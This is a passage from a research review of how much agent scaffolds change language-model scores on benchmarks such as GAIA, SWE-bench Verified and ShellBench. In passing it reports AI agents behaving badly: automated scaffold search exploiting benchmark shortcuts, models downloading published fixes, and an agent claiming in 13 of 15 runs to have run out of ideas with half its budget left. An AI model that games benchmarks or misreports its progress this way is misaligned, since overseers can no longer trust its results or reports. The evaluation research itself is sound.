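The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points. Treating the lost attempts as failures probably understates it, because that counts a fault in Anthropic's software against the scaffold. The error arose after Inspect had removed older web addresses from a long context, so it probably affected harder questions more often. Leaving the lost attempts out therefore probably overstates the gap, because it assumes they would have succeeded as often as the rest. If they had succeeded at ReAct's rate of 56%, the gap would be about 23 points.

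A bigger problem is that the ReAct agent had different tools. The two planning scaffolds gave the model a search tool and a text editor. ReAct had no editor and used a web browser that the model had to operate page by page, which may be why it made 22 tool calls per attempt on Level 2, compared with 9 and 6 for the others. Comparisons with ReAct therefore can't separate the effect of the loop from the effect of the tools. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus's Level 2 scores under them differ by 4 points with all attempts included and by about 1 point without the faulty ones.

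The structure of the loop did affect some other models' scores, but in opposite directions. With all attempts included, Haiku scored 20 points higher on Level 2 with planner-actor-rater than with planner-then-executor, while Gemini scored 11 points lower.

Starace also switched reasoning off for every model to save money, although the registered plan was to keep it on. A reasoning model normally works out an approach before it acts, so a scaffold that requires a written plan may have helped more in this study than it would in ordinary use.

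One registered prediction was that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Without the faulty attempts, the gaps between scaffolds on Level 1 fit this well, at 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, and Starace rejects the prediction. Perhaps a strong model has more ability for a poor scaffold to waste when the task is hard. Or Opus may have had little room to improve on Level 1, where it already scored 83% in ReAct.

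"Rejected" is too strong a word for this result. ReAct was the worst scaffold on Level 2 for both Sonnet and Opus, but it also had different tools from the other scaffolds, so the tools may explain part of the gap. GPT-5.5 had the highest ReAct score on Level 2 and the smallest gap, and none of the differences between its scaffolds is statistically distinguishable from zero. A best-minus-worst gap can never be negative, so chance alone will produce one even if the scaffolds are equally good.

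### Changing the scaffold and running it again

Few comparisons of scaffolds repeat the same test to see how much the score changes between runs. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran each of two models once in each of three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in both of the others. Even the largest difference, 8 points, has a 95% interval of 0 to 18 points.

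Token counts differed far more. With Qwen, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many. The ratio for MiniMax was similar. The number of turns hardly differed, so the gap comes from the tokens counted per turn.

Goose may well use fewer tokens than OpenCode, but probably not by a factor of 40. Its total averages about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too low because an agent normally resends its instructions, tool descriptions and history to the model every turn. In the deliberately minimal scaffold in Liu and Han (2026), *What Does a Harness Buy?*, the instructions and tool descriptions alone come to about 800 tokens. Vats and Golev acknowledge that differences in accounting may contribute to the gap. Goose reports a single total, whereas the OpenCode count includes text that the model provider had cached.

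Liu and Han priced the tokens from each run and found much smaller differences in cost. With one model, the most expensive of their three scaffolds cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest, but with Claude Opus 5.5 it cost less than 10% more.

One study ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug fixes from public Python projects. The study also repeated many runs with nothing changed, and this previously missing control is its main contribution. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%.

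Liu and Han tested four of the models on the other 445 tasks that they could score. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. The first time they tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, its scores in the three scaffolds differed by at most 0.2 points. When they repeated the test, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by a statistically significant 3.4 points, but the difference disappeared once they combined the results.

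Small benchmarks make such mistakes likely. Liu and Han calculate that a test on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. So an 8-point difference on 50 tasks is weak evidence of any effect, and finding no significant difference on a test that small is equally weak evidence that none exists.

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result on a larger scale and outside programming. They ran 12 models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records, with 53,100 attempts in total. For the 11 models that ran in all five scaffolds, each scaffold's average score was between 42.9% and 45.2%. OpenClaw, a scaffold that several of the researchers maintain, came first by a hundredth of a point.

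### How much is the model and how much the scaffold

Koc and colleagues split the variation in scores into parts. If $y_{ms}$ is the score of model $m$ in scaffold $s$, then

$$y_{ms} = \mu + a_m + b_s + r_{ms}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is how far the model's own average lies from it, $b_s$ is the same for the scaffold, and $r_{ms}$ is whatever is left. The leftover part contains both chance and *interaction*, the extent to which a scaffold suits some models better than others. Squaring each part and adding up over all the pairs gives its share of the total variation. Models accounted for 95.7%, scaffolds for 0.4% and the leftover for 4.0%.

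These shares depend heavily on which models are included. The 11 models ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%, so the model was bound to have the largest share. Among the five best models, the model's share falls to 65.6% and the scaffold's rises to 16.5%. The scaffold therefore matters more to someone choosing between leading models than the first set of figures suggests.

Gundlach and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that scaffolds explain more of the variation in scores than models do. They used results for 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which usually tests a model in both a general-purpose scaffold and one designed for the benchmark. They first predicted each score, in log-odds, from the benchmark and the logarithm of the price, which explained about 52% of the variation (adjusted $R^2$ of 0.519). Adding the identity of the scaffold improved this prediction more than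 adding the identity of the model.

The two results are compatible. Stronger models usually cost more, so adjusting for price first probably removes part of the difference between models. HAL's scaffolds also differ more than those in *ShellBench*. HAL's general-purpose scaffold makes the model take every action by writing Python code, and it does very badly on some tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that moving from SWE-agent, a scaffold for fixing bugs, to HAL's general-purpose one cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. All five scaffolds in *ShellBench*, by contrast, are finished products that people use.

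Gundlach and colleagues used the same baseline, HAL's general-purpose scaffold, when they found hundredfold savings in their strongest cases, including on CORE-Bench. They warn that their results are relative to this baseline, and that one without tools would have made the other scaffolds look even better. The specialised scaffolds may also fit the quirks of their own benchmarks.

Some scaffold effects in HAL reverse from one model to another. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, the specialised scaffold made models cheaper to run and more accurate. But on GAIA, switching from the general-purpose scaffold to a specialised research scaffold helped some models and harmed others. Any two models had only a 58% chance of ranking in the same order under both scaffolds.

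The scaffold can also change which of two leading models scores higher. In *ShellBench*, GPT-6 Astra scored 4.3 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 in a light scaffold called Pi, but 7.6 points lower in Claude Code.

### Fit between a model and its scaffold

CORE-Bench is the most striking example. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 78% when it ran in Claude Code, even before the team corrected the benchmark's grading.

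*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* also reports results for other Claude models, which help to explain Opus 4.5's 36-point jump. Switching to Claude Code raised Sonnet 4's score from 33% to 47% and Sonnet 4.5's from 44% to 62%, while Opus 4.1's fell by almost ten points from 51%. In the old scaffold, Opus 4.5 had scored 9 points lower than Opus 4.1, the model it replaced, which suggests that the scaffold was limiting its performance. The benchmark has only about 45 tasks, so that 9-point gap and Opus 4.1's drop could each be due to chance, but the 36-point jump is very unlikely to be.

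Training can make a model depend on a particular scaffold, so that the same weights score lower in others. *DCAS* (2026) tested four open models of 30 to 32 billion weights that developers had fine-tuned on recordings of agents at work. Each lost points in at least one scaffold it had not trained with, while the models they were fine-tuned from varied less. One scored just 8.4% in OpenCode because it wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode could not read.

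However, a developer's own scaffold is not always the best one for its model. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared several developers' scaffolds with Inspect on 570 cases. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in its developer's scaffold than in Inspect, while the Claude, GPT and Qwen models showed no clear difference. GLM scored 6.8 points lower in ZCode, a product of its developer, Zhipu. Zhipu had advertised ZCode as 2.4 points better than Claude Code.

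Claude Code no longer seems to give Claude models a large advantage either. Of the 45 hard bug fixes, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs with Claude Code, compared with 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. In *ShellBench*, Claude Fable 5.2 did best in Hermes. Claude Code's clearest effect in that benchmark was to lower the scores of some competitors' models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol scored at least 7 points lower in Claude Code than in any other scaffold.

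A poor fit between a model and a scaffold often has a mundane cause. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's success rate on bug fixes was 8 to 9 points lower than those of the other two scaffolds. Liu and Han traced this mainly to a limit on the length of a single response. Claude Code prompts the model to continue when it reaches the limit, but OpenCode does not, and 34 of its attempts ended at the limit, 33 of them in failure. When Liu and Han raised the limit and repeated the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which is consistent with their explanation but could be chance ($p = 0.076$).

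Some apparent differences in ability come from the grading criteria. The restaurant task in *ShellBench* requires the agent to name the files behind its recommendation. GPT-6.1 Sol failed eight of nine attempts in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, and one of nine in OpenClaw, only because it left out some of these names. When Koc and colleagues ignored the criteria for naming sources and avoiding outdated information, Codex rose from fourth place to first. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a different problem, in which Opus 4.5 wasted most of several attempts on a script that never printed its results.

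Improvements made to a scaffold for one model can also fail to carry over to another. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) used automated search to improve scaffolds for one model, then ran them with another developer's model. One scored 11 points lower than the scaffold the search had started from. Another fed all of the model's notes back to it at every turn. The new model wrote longer notes, which overflowed its context, and at the highest reasoning setting the scaffold returned nothing on 99 of 372 tasks.

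### SWE-bench Verified and its ceiling

Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. It concludes that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, though results from two models are limited evidence of a trend.

Older comparisons show differences of a similar size or larger. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%, and that switching from SWE-agent to the Agentless scaffold raised GPT-4o's from 23% to 33.2%. DeepSeek R1 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless. In Brand and Denain's own runs, some models often could not call the tools at all, and each such run counted as a failure. Some scaffolds also generate several solutions and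 choose one, so part of their advantage may come from extra computation.

In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits all at once. Scores rose significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, but nobody can say how much of the rise came from the scaffold. The new default scaffold is still a simple loop with a command line, two editing tools and a reminder of how many tokens remain.

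SWE-bench Verified is now a poor benchmark, and Epoch AI labels it "flawed". OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them reliably. Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82. Many had hidden tests that rejected correct solutions or checked for features missing from the task description. OpenAI also found signs that models had seen test material in training, a problem known as contamination. All the leading models it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

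Contamination can distort a comparison of scaffolds in either direction. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts, so a scaffold with web search could have shown a large gain unrelated to programming. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

Memorised fixes can narrow the differences between scaffolds, because the model can recall them in any scaffold. In Claude Code, without web access, Claude Opus 5.5 failed only about 34 of 492 tasks, fewer than half as many as OpenAI considers faulty, so it had probably memorised some of the details that the hidden tests require. Scaffolds might therefore differ more on unfamiliar code than they did in Liu and Han's main test. But differences were also small when Liu and Han ran one model on spreadsheet editing and data analysis, and *ShellBench* uses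 newly written tasks.

### Repairs and gains above a working baseline

Many of the largest gains come from repairing a bad connection between a model, a scaffold and a test. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) ran coding scaffolds on fixed models and found substantial differences. According to Liu and Han, one scaffold in that study scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. That 54-point gain, the largest in these studies, came from connecting the agent properly. Fixing a scaffold that can't read a model's tool calls is the same kind of repair. Such repairs help anyone whose agent isn't working, but they are little evidence of how much a careful user could add to an agent that already works.

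A fairer measure takes a simple, working scaffold as its baseline. The table does this for three studies, with mini-SWE-agent as the baseline for bug fixes (Liu and Han), Pi for everyday tasks (Koc and colleagues) and ReAct for GAIA (Starace). The last two columns show the change in points from the baseline to the best and the worst of the other scaffolds.

| Model and tasks | Baseline score | Best alternative | Worst alternative |
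|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, bug fixes | 93.1% | +2.0 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, bug fixes | 79.3% | −1.1 | −9.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, everyday tasks | 65.3% | −0.6 | −9.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, everyday tasks | 61.0% | +4.3 | −1.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, everyday tasks | 54.6% | +9.1 | −0.5 |
| Muse Wonder Full, everyday tasks | 56.0% | −6.6 | −17.9 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA Level 2 | 76.4% | +5.8 | +1.6 |

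The gains are all below 10 points, and picking the best of several alternatives makes them look slightly larger than they are. For three of the seven models, no alternative beat the baseline. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) also suggests that changing the scaffold adds little. It compared mini-SWE-agent with three other scaffolds, using four models on 58 chains of coding tasks. None of the other scaffolds beat mini-SWE-agent with any model. Five of the 12 model-scaffold pairings were clearly worse, and the worst lost 29 points.

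There are exceptions. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, a scaffold called Hermes Agent had the highest average score with all three models, so a consistently better scaffold may exist for some kinds of work. Starace's results for Opus and Gemini on Level 2 are also more than 10 points above ReAct, though the tools changed as well in that comparison.

None of this measures how far the best possible scaffold would raise a score, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge of their own data. Let $S(h)$ be a model's score in scaffold $h$, let $H$ be the set of scaffolds in a study, and let $h_0$ be the baseline. The study measures the spread

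$$\max_{h \in H} S(h) - \min_{h \in H} S(h)$$

whereas the elicitation gap that scaffolds could close is

$$\sup_{\text{all } h} S(h) - S(h_0)$$

where the supremum covers every scaffold that anyone could build. The best score in the study sets a minimum for that gap but no maximum. The worst score tells us nothing about it, and adding a broken scaffold to the study would widen the spread without changing what the model can do.

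A model could also have a lot of unused ability despite a narrow spread, because existing scaffolds are much alike. Most run a similar loop and give the model a command line and a way to edit files. Liu and Han compared the sets of files that an agent edited in two attempts at the same task, on a scale where 1 means identical. Pairs of runs in the same scaffold scored 0.80, and pairs in different scaffolds scored 0.79. Either the model settles on the same approach in any scaffold, or these scaffolds are too similar to change its approach.

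*ShellBench* provides direct evidence of unused ability. Averaged over the five scaffolds, GPT-6 Astra solved 62.5% of tasks on a single attempt and 75.1% at least once in three attempts. This 12.6-point gap is larger than the 9.9-point gap between its best and worst scaffolds. A user who could reliably recognise a successful attempt could gain those 12.6 points by running each task three times, without changing the model or improving the agent loop.

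## Whether more work on a good scaffold still pays

Some researchers have tested how much a team with a working scaffold would gain from several more months of effort more directly than by comparing finished scaffolds, which doesn't show that gain. They have improved a scaffold in steps, followed it through its releases, or had an AI agent rewrite it.

### METR's tests in 2024 and 2026

In early 2024, METR measured how much OpenAI's training had added to GPT-4's performance and how much more METR could add. It used 195 tasks, such as building a small web server, repairing a broken server and answering science questions. METR had not used any of them to develop its agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point scores had stopped rising.

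In a simple scaffold with a command line and Python, the GPT-4 base model solved 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30%. This comparison allows fine-tuning, and the 25-point gain is about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

METR then kept the June 2023 version and worked on the scaffold. It added tools for browsing, file editing and images, adjusted the prompts, and had the model propose eight actions at each step. A reward model, trained to rate outputs, picked one. The score rose to 38%. The acting model's weights stayed fixed, but the reward model was a copy of it that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings. METR's work multiplied the odds of success by about 1.4, compared with about 8 for OpenAI's earlier training.

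METR reports that its 8-point gain was not statistically significant. Each of the two scores has a 95% interval of about 6 points either way. If their errors were independent, the interval for the difference would be

$$8 \pm \sqrt{6^2 + 6^2} \approx 8 \pm 8.5$$

which just includes zero. It also includes a gain of 16 points, or nearly two-thirds of what OpenAI's training had added, so the experiment doesn't show that METR's work achieved little.

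METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent. But it expected "substantial headroom" to remain, and it had not tried obvious techniques such as fine-tuning the acting model on human demonstrations. It also warned that OpenAI had probably optimised GPT-4 less for dangerous tasks than for ordinary ones, which could leave more room for easy improvements on the dangerous ones.

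The 5% starting point is probably too low, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. Extra scaffolding could also lower performance. With the same model, two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one.

By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had put far more engineering into Claude Code and Codex than METR had put into its own scaffolds. In February, METR tested whether that work led to longer time horizons. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe.

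Neither comparison found a significant difference. METR used a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times and recalculates the result each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the redraws, which is close to even. Codex beat Triframe, METR's own scaffold, in only 14.5%, so the evidence weakly favours Triframe.

One possible explanation was that the commercial scaffolds needed more tokens. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 had 16 million. METR worked out how each agent would have scored if it had stopped earlier, and found that the score for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly leveled off. It therefore repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, but the time horizon barely changed.

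The test has other limits:

- Claude Code and Codex usually have a person checking the work, but METR's agents ran alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help to a user who did not exist. METR thinks small changes, such as a prompt not to give up early, could improve results moderately.
- OpenAI makes a version of GPT-5 specifically for Codex, and METR did not test it. METR doubts that it would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would be a substantial gain.
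- In preliminary runs, Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct than in Triframe, and GPT-5 the reverse. Each commercial scaffold therefore competed against whichever of METR's two scaffolds seemed to suit the model better.

The bootstrap percentages also show how often one scaffold came out ahead, but not by how much. METR concludes that the choice of scaffold makes no "huge difference" for these two models, and the data don't support a stronger claim. Its earlier, less thorough checks with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also found no major improvement.

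### Thirty-five releases of Qwen Code

Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tested 35 successive releases of one scaffold, Alibaba's open-source coding agent Qwen Code, with the same open model, Qwen3-Next-80B. They ran each release twice on 50 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 3,500 runs.

The releases solved between 23% and 39% of the tasks, with an average of 30.5%. One of the earliest releases had the highest score. The rank correlation between release order and score was 0.208 ($p = 0.231$), so there was no significant upward trend. With only 35 releases, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.1 and 0.5, so a modest improvement is still possible.

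Much of the spread between 23% and 39% is probably noise. The two runs of a task had different outcomes 12.3% of the time, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 points for each release's score. The scores of 35 equally good releases would span about 10 points by chance alone. The actual range was 16 points, so some releases were probably better than others.

Token use rose much more clearly than scores. The first nine releases used about 391,000 tokens per task and the latest about 668,000, an increase of over 70%. Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute this partly to an 8% longer starting prompt and partly to the agent taking 18% more turns. The scaffold resends the whole history at every turn, so the two effects compound. One update raised token use by 52% in a day without changing the success rate. Another more than doubled token use while the score rose from 26% to 33%. That rise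 is only about two standard errors, and among 34 such updates, one that large could easily occur by chance.

This is good evidence that ordinary product development doesn't reliably make a fixed model better at fixing bugs. It is weaker evidence about what a determined effort could achieve, because much of the work had other aims, such as translating the interface and supporting new output formats. Ben Sghaier and colleagues stopped every run after 600 seconds, which may have hurt the later releases more because they took more turns. They also had to leave out the earliest releases, which could not connect to a locally hosted model, so they would have missed any large gains made at the start.

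### Narrowing gaps and extra agents

For each date, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the strongest model in a plain ReAct agent with the strongest agent using the best scaffold built outside AISI. On SWE-bench, the better scaffold's advantage peaked in late 2024, when it raised the average success rate by almost 40%. At times, the newest model in a plain ReAct agent could not match the best agent from the previous generation.

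In AISI's most recent tests, the gap appeared to be narrowing. AISI doesn't claim that scaffolding has stopped working, because scores may have been nearing the benchmark's ceiling, or developers may not yet have adapted their scaffolds to the newest models. Flaws in SWE-bench Verified and leaked solutions add to the uncertainty. The models also changed throughout, so the narrowing doesn't show that further scaffold work brings diminishing returns on any single model.

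A popular way to extend a scaffold is to run several agents that coordinate. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four multi-agent designs in 260 configurations, keeping the total number of steps roughly equal. They report that once a single agent solves more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tends to lower the score.

The averages for individual benchmarks fit that threshold less well. The table shows the four benchmarks for which Kim, Gu and colleagues give an average single-agent score. The changes are relative to that score, so a 50% rise would take a score of 30% to 45%.

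| Benchmark | Single agent | Worst multi-agent design | Best multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |

Web browsing and financial analysis had similar single-agent scores but very different multi-agent results, and the best design for office tasks gained a little despite starting well above 45%. The structure of the task may explain much of this. Several agents can research a company in parallel, but making an object in Minecraft may take only three moves in a fixed order, and splitting them among agents wastes effort. *PACE* (2026) also notes that the high and low baseline scores in such studies come from different benchmarks.

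On SWE-bench Verified, where most of the single agents scored above 45%, all four multi-agent designs did 2 to 15% worse. These results come from only 20 tasks per configuration.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested the 45% threshold in customer service, where a simulated user reveals information turn by turn. The single agent was the better choice at every level of ability tested, so even weak agents did not gain from coordination. But only two of the tested combinations were clearly below 45%, and replacing the simulated user turned one tie into a 10-point gain for the multi-agent system.

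Extra agents plausibly help less as a single agent improves, but 45% is not a general cut-off, and strong models can still gain something from them. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, letting Claude Opus 4.6 start subagents improved its results on BrowseComp, a hard web-search benchmark, by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs.

### Automated search for a better scaffold

People can try only a few scaffold designs by hand, so researchers have begun to automate the search. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a coding agent reads the code, scores and logs of earlier scaffolds, works out why they failed and writes a new version. The weights of the model doing the tasks stay fixed. If a better scaffold could improve that model's performance a good deal, this kind of search should find some of the improvement.

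Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tried a similar method on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and started with a scaffold whose only tool was a command line. The search used 45 tasks to improve the scaffold and 10 more to choose the best version. The original and new scaffolds both averaged 63.2% on the remaining 34 tasks.

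With only 34 tasks, each one is worth almost 3 points, so this experiment could have missed a small gain. Wang and colleagues also compared several ways of using five attempts per task on the full benchmark. The middle column of the table shows results when the agent had no tests to check its work. The right-hand column shows results when it had the task's tests, and counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

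| Method, average of three models | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Search for one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A scaffold revised separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

As in *ShellBench*, the models could do more than a single attempt showed. When tests were available, trying five times with the same scaffold raised the share of tasks solved by about 14 percentage points. Using the five attempts to search for a better scaffold worked less well. Even when tests guided the search, single attempts succeeded only 69.7% of the time on average.

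Other studies of automated search report large gains, so it matters where those gains come from. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, split each gain into three parts:

$$\Delta S = O + T + G$$

Here $\Delta S$ is the improvement on the tasks used for the search. $O$ is the part of that improvement that disappears when researchers remove shortcuts fitted to the benchmark, and $T$ is what the original scaffold gains from the same amount of extra computation. The remainder, $G$, is an upper bound on the general improvement, because some shortcuts may go undetected.

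In the 21 settings with a significant gain, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%, which leaves at most about a third for other causes. On one mathematics benchmark, 21 of the 35 questions used for the search included an option stating that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proven. That option was the right answer every time, and all three search methods found this pattern.

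Their results for Claude Opus 4.8 are the most relevant to a strong model. The search added nothing on SWE-bench Verified. It added 48.6 points on the mathematics benchmark, all from the shortcut. It also raised the score on a test of creativity, but extra computation explained three-quarters of that gain.

Even a genuine gain may come mainly from succeeding more often on tasks the model could already sometimes do. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, optimised a scaffold for a 20-billion-weight open model on a legal classification task. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 25 points, but the share of tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts rose by only 3. The new scaffold is therefore a very large improvement for a user who gets one attempt, but makes little difference to someone who can try 64 times and recognise a right answer.

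On search tasks, a better scaffold can improve reliability and also help a model find information it otherwise would not. In one example, Kim, Seo and colleagues' original scaffold repeated the user's question as its second search query and never found the necessary article in 128 attempts. The optimised scaffold searched for the name it had just found and answered correctly 122 times.

### Scaffold functions that move into the model

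Developers can make a scaffold less valuable by training the next model to do what the scaffold does. In one of several examples from Anthropic's work on agents that build whole applications, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when it estimated that it was near its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers had the scaffold clear the context and start a fresh agent with a handover note. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not have this problem, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the resets "dead weight" on that model.

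The same thing happened to a rule that made the agent build one feature at a time. It helped Opus 4.5, but an engineer removed it when Opus 4.6 could keep a long project coherent without it. Other parts of the scaffold remained useful. Without a separate planning agent, Opus 4.6 built applications with fewer features. An evaluator agent that clicked through the finished application still caught problems in the hardest parts of a build, but it wasted money on work the model could already do reliably.

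These are one engineer's judgements of a small number of projects, not a controlled experiment. When the engineer first cut the scaffold back drastically, it performed worse than the original. The full scaffold could also make a large difference. When Opus 4.5 was asked to build a program for making video games, the version it built alone produced games that did not respond to the controls. With the full scaffold, the games were playable, but the work cost more than 20 times as much.

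This process may explain why plain agents appear to be catching up with elaborate ones in AISI's data. It doesn't reduce what a scaffold can add to an older model, because that model's weights don't change. Someone still using Sonnet 4.5 would have as much reason to use context resets as before.

### Where simple changes doubled the score

In June 2026, the research group Fulcrum reported much larger gains from simple changes. In its tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would lead a smaller model to produce poems a hidden judge liked. The agent did not know the judge's preferences and had to infer them from scores, of which it could buy only a limited number. The weights were fixed, and two general changes together roughly doubled the final score at every budget tested:

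- *A prompt about what is possible.* Fulcrum told the agent that it could learn the task from feedback and that near-perfect scores were achievable, and advised it to keep testing different ideas.
- *A handoff to a fresh agent.* When the agent submitted its work, a new agent took over with the files, the saved prompt and a summary.

Frequently shortening the context also helped. With GPT-5.5, adding only the statement about what was achievable raised the score on Fulcrum's normalised scale from 0.133 to 0.412.

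Several other changes failed. When the scaffold kept the run going until the agent had used 95% of its scores, the agent wasted scores by rescoring old prompts in large batches. When the scaffold answered every submission with an instruction to work harder, the agent claimed in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of useful ideas, although on average more than half the budget was left. A manager agent that divided the budget among other agents did not help, and neither did a long instruction to try really hard.

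Part of the doubling comes from extra computation. In one comparison, runs with handoffs or shortened contexts used about 2.4 times as many tokens as runs with the prompt alone, and they improved at about the same rate per token. These changes mainly kept the agent working longer, which helps if an agent gives up too early but would help less with an agent that already used its full token budget.

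The prompt also told the agent that scores of around 9 were possible and that a score of around 4 was far from the best. Many users would not have this information, because someone with a new research problem usually doesn't know whether a much better solution exists. If they tell the agent that one exists and they are wrong, the agent may waste a lot of effort.

Even so, Fulcrum's result is strong evidence that simple scaffolding can still improve the performance of recent models. Anthropic no longer needed context resets for building applications with Opus 4.5, but Fulcrum found that they helped the later Opus 4.6 on a different kind of task.

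### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Most of the evidence for small returns comes from programming and command-line work, which developers have trained models to do for years. Wang and colleagues suspected that this partly explained their result on Terminal-Bench, so they also tested computer games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover, and EdgeBench includes five long games such as NetHack. The agent either kept trying with a fixed scaffold or, within the same budget, could rewrite its own memory, tools and instructions as it played.

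| Games and model | Fixed scaffold | Agent rewrites its scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 77.5 |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 38.2 |
| EdgeBench, Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.3 | 54.7 |
| EdgeBench, GPT-5.4 | 45.9 | 49.8 |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores rose by about 80%, but some of that gain came from restoring a feature that Wang and colleagues had removed. Their fixed scaffold was a version of VISTA, an existing scaffold for these games, without its memory. With VISTA's usual memory, Opus 4.8 scored 59.3. Letting it rewrite the scaffold raised its score about 18 points above that, compared with 34 points above the version without memory. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the gain over VISTA with memory was about 12 points. These are still large improvements on a scaffold that specialists had designed for the benchmark. In several cases, tools that an agent wrote for itself enabled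 it to solve games that no other set-up had solved.

The agent tailored these changes to one game at a time, so they don't make a better general scaffold. Better models may also make them unnecessary, since VISTA's developers report perfect scores on all 25 public games with Claude Opus 5.0.

These games are less familiar to models than Terminal-Bench, and they also provide more feedback. Like Fulcrum's tasks, they give the agent detailed feedback many times during a long run, so an agent that remembers what it has tried can keep improving. Most bug fixes offer fewer chances to improve this way. Switching scaffolds rarely helped much on the everyday tasks in *ShellBench*, even though they were newly written, which suggests that new tasks alone are not enough for a scaffold change to help. However, developers probably train models on similar everyday work, so these tasks may still have been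 familiar.

Nobody has yet varied familiarity and feedback separately, so it isn't clear which matters more. Returns to more scaffolding work seem to diminish quickly on short, well-practised tasks once a basic loop works, but there is no good evidence that they diminish as quickly on long, unfamiliar tasks where the agent can measure its progress. Some dangerous uses of AI might be tasks of this kind, which adds weight to METR's 2024 warning that a small gain on ordinary agent tasks may be a poor guide to the gains available on dangerous ones.

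## What larger inference budgets add

Fulcrum's best changes worked mainly by keeping an agent running longer. A simpler way to get more from a released model is to let it use more tokens without changing its weights or scaffold. All results in this section are for fixed weights.

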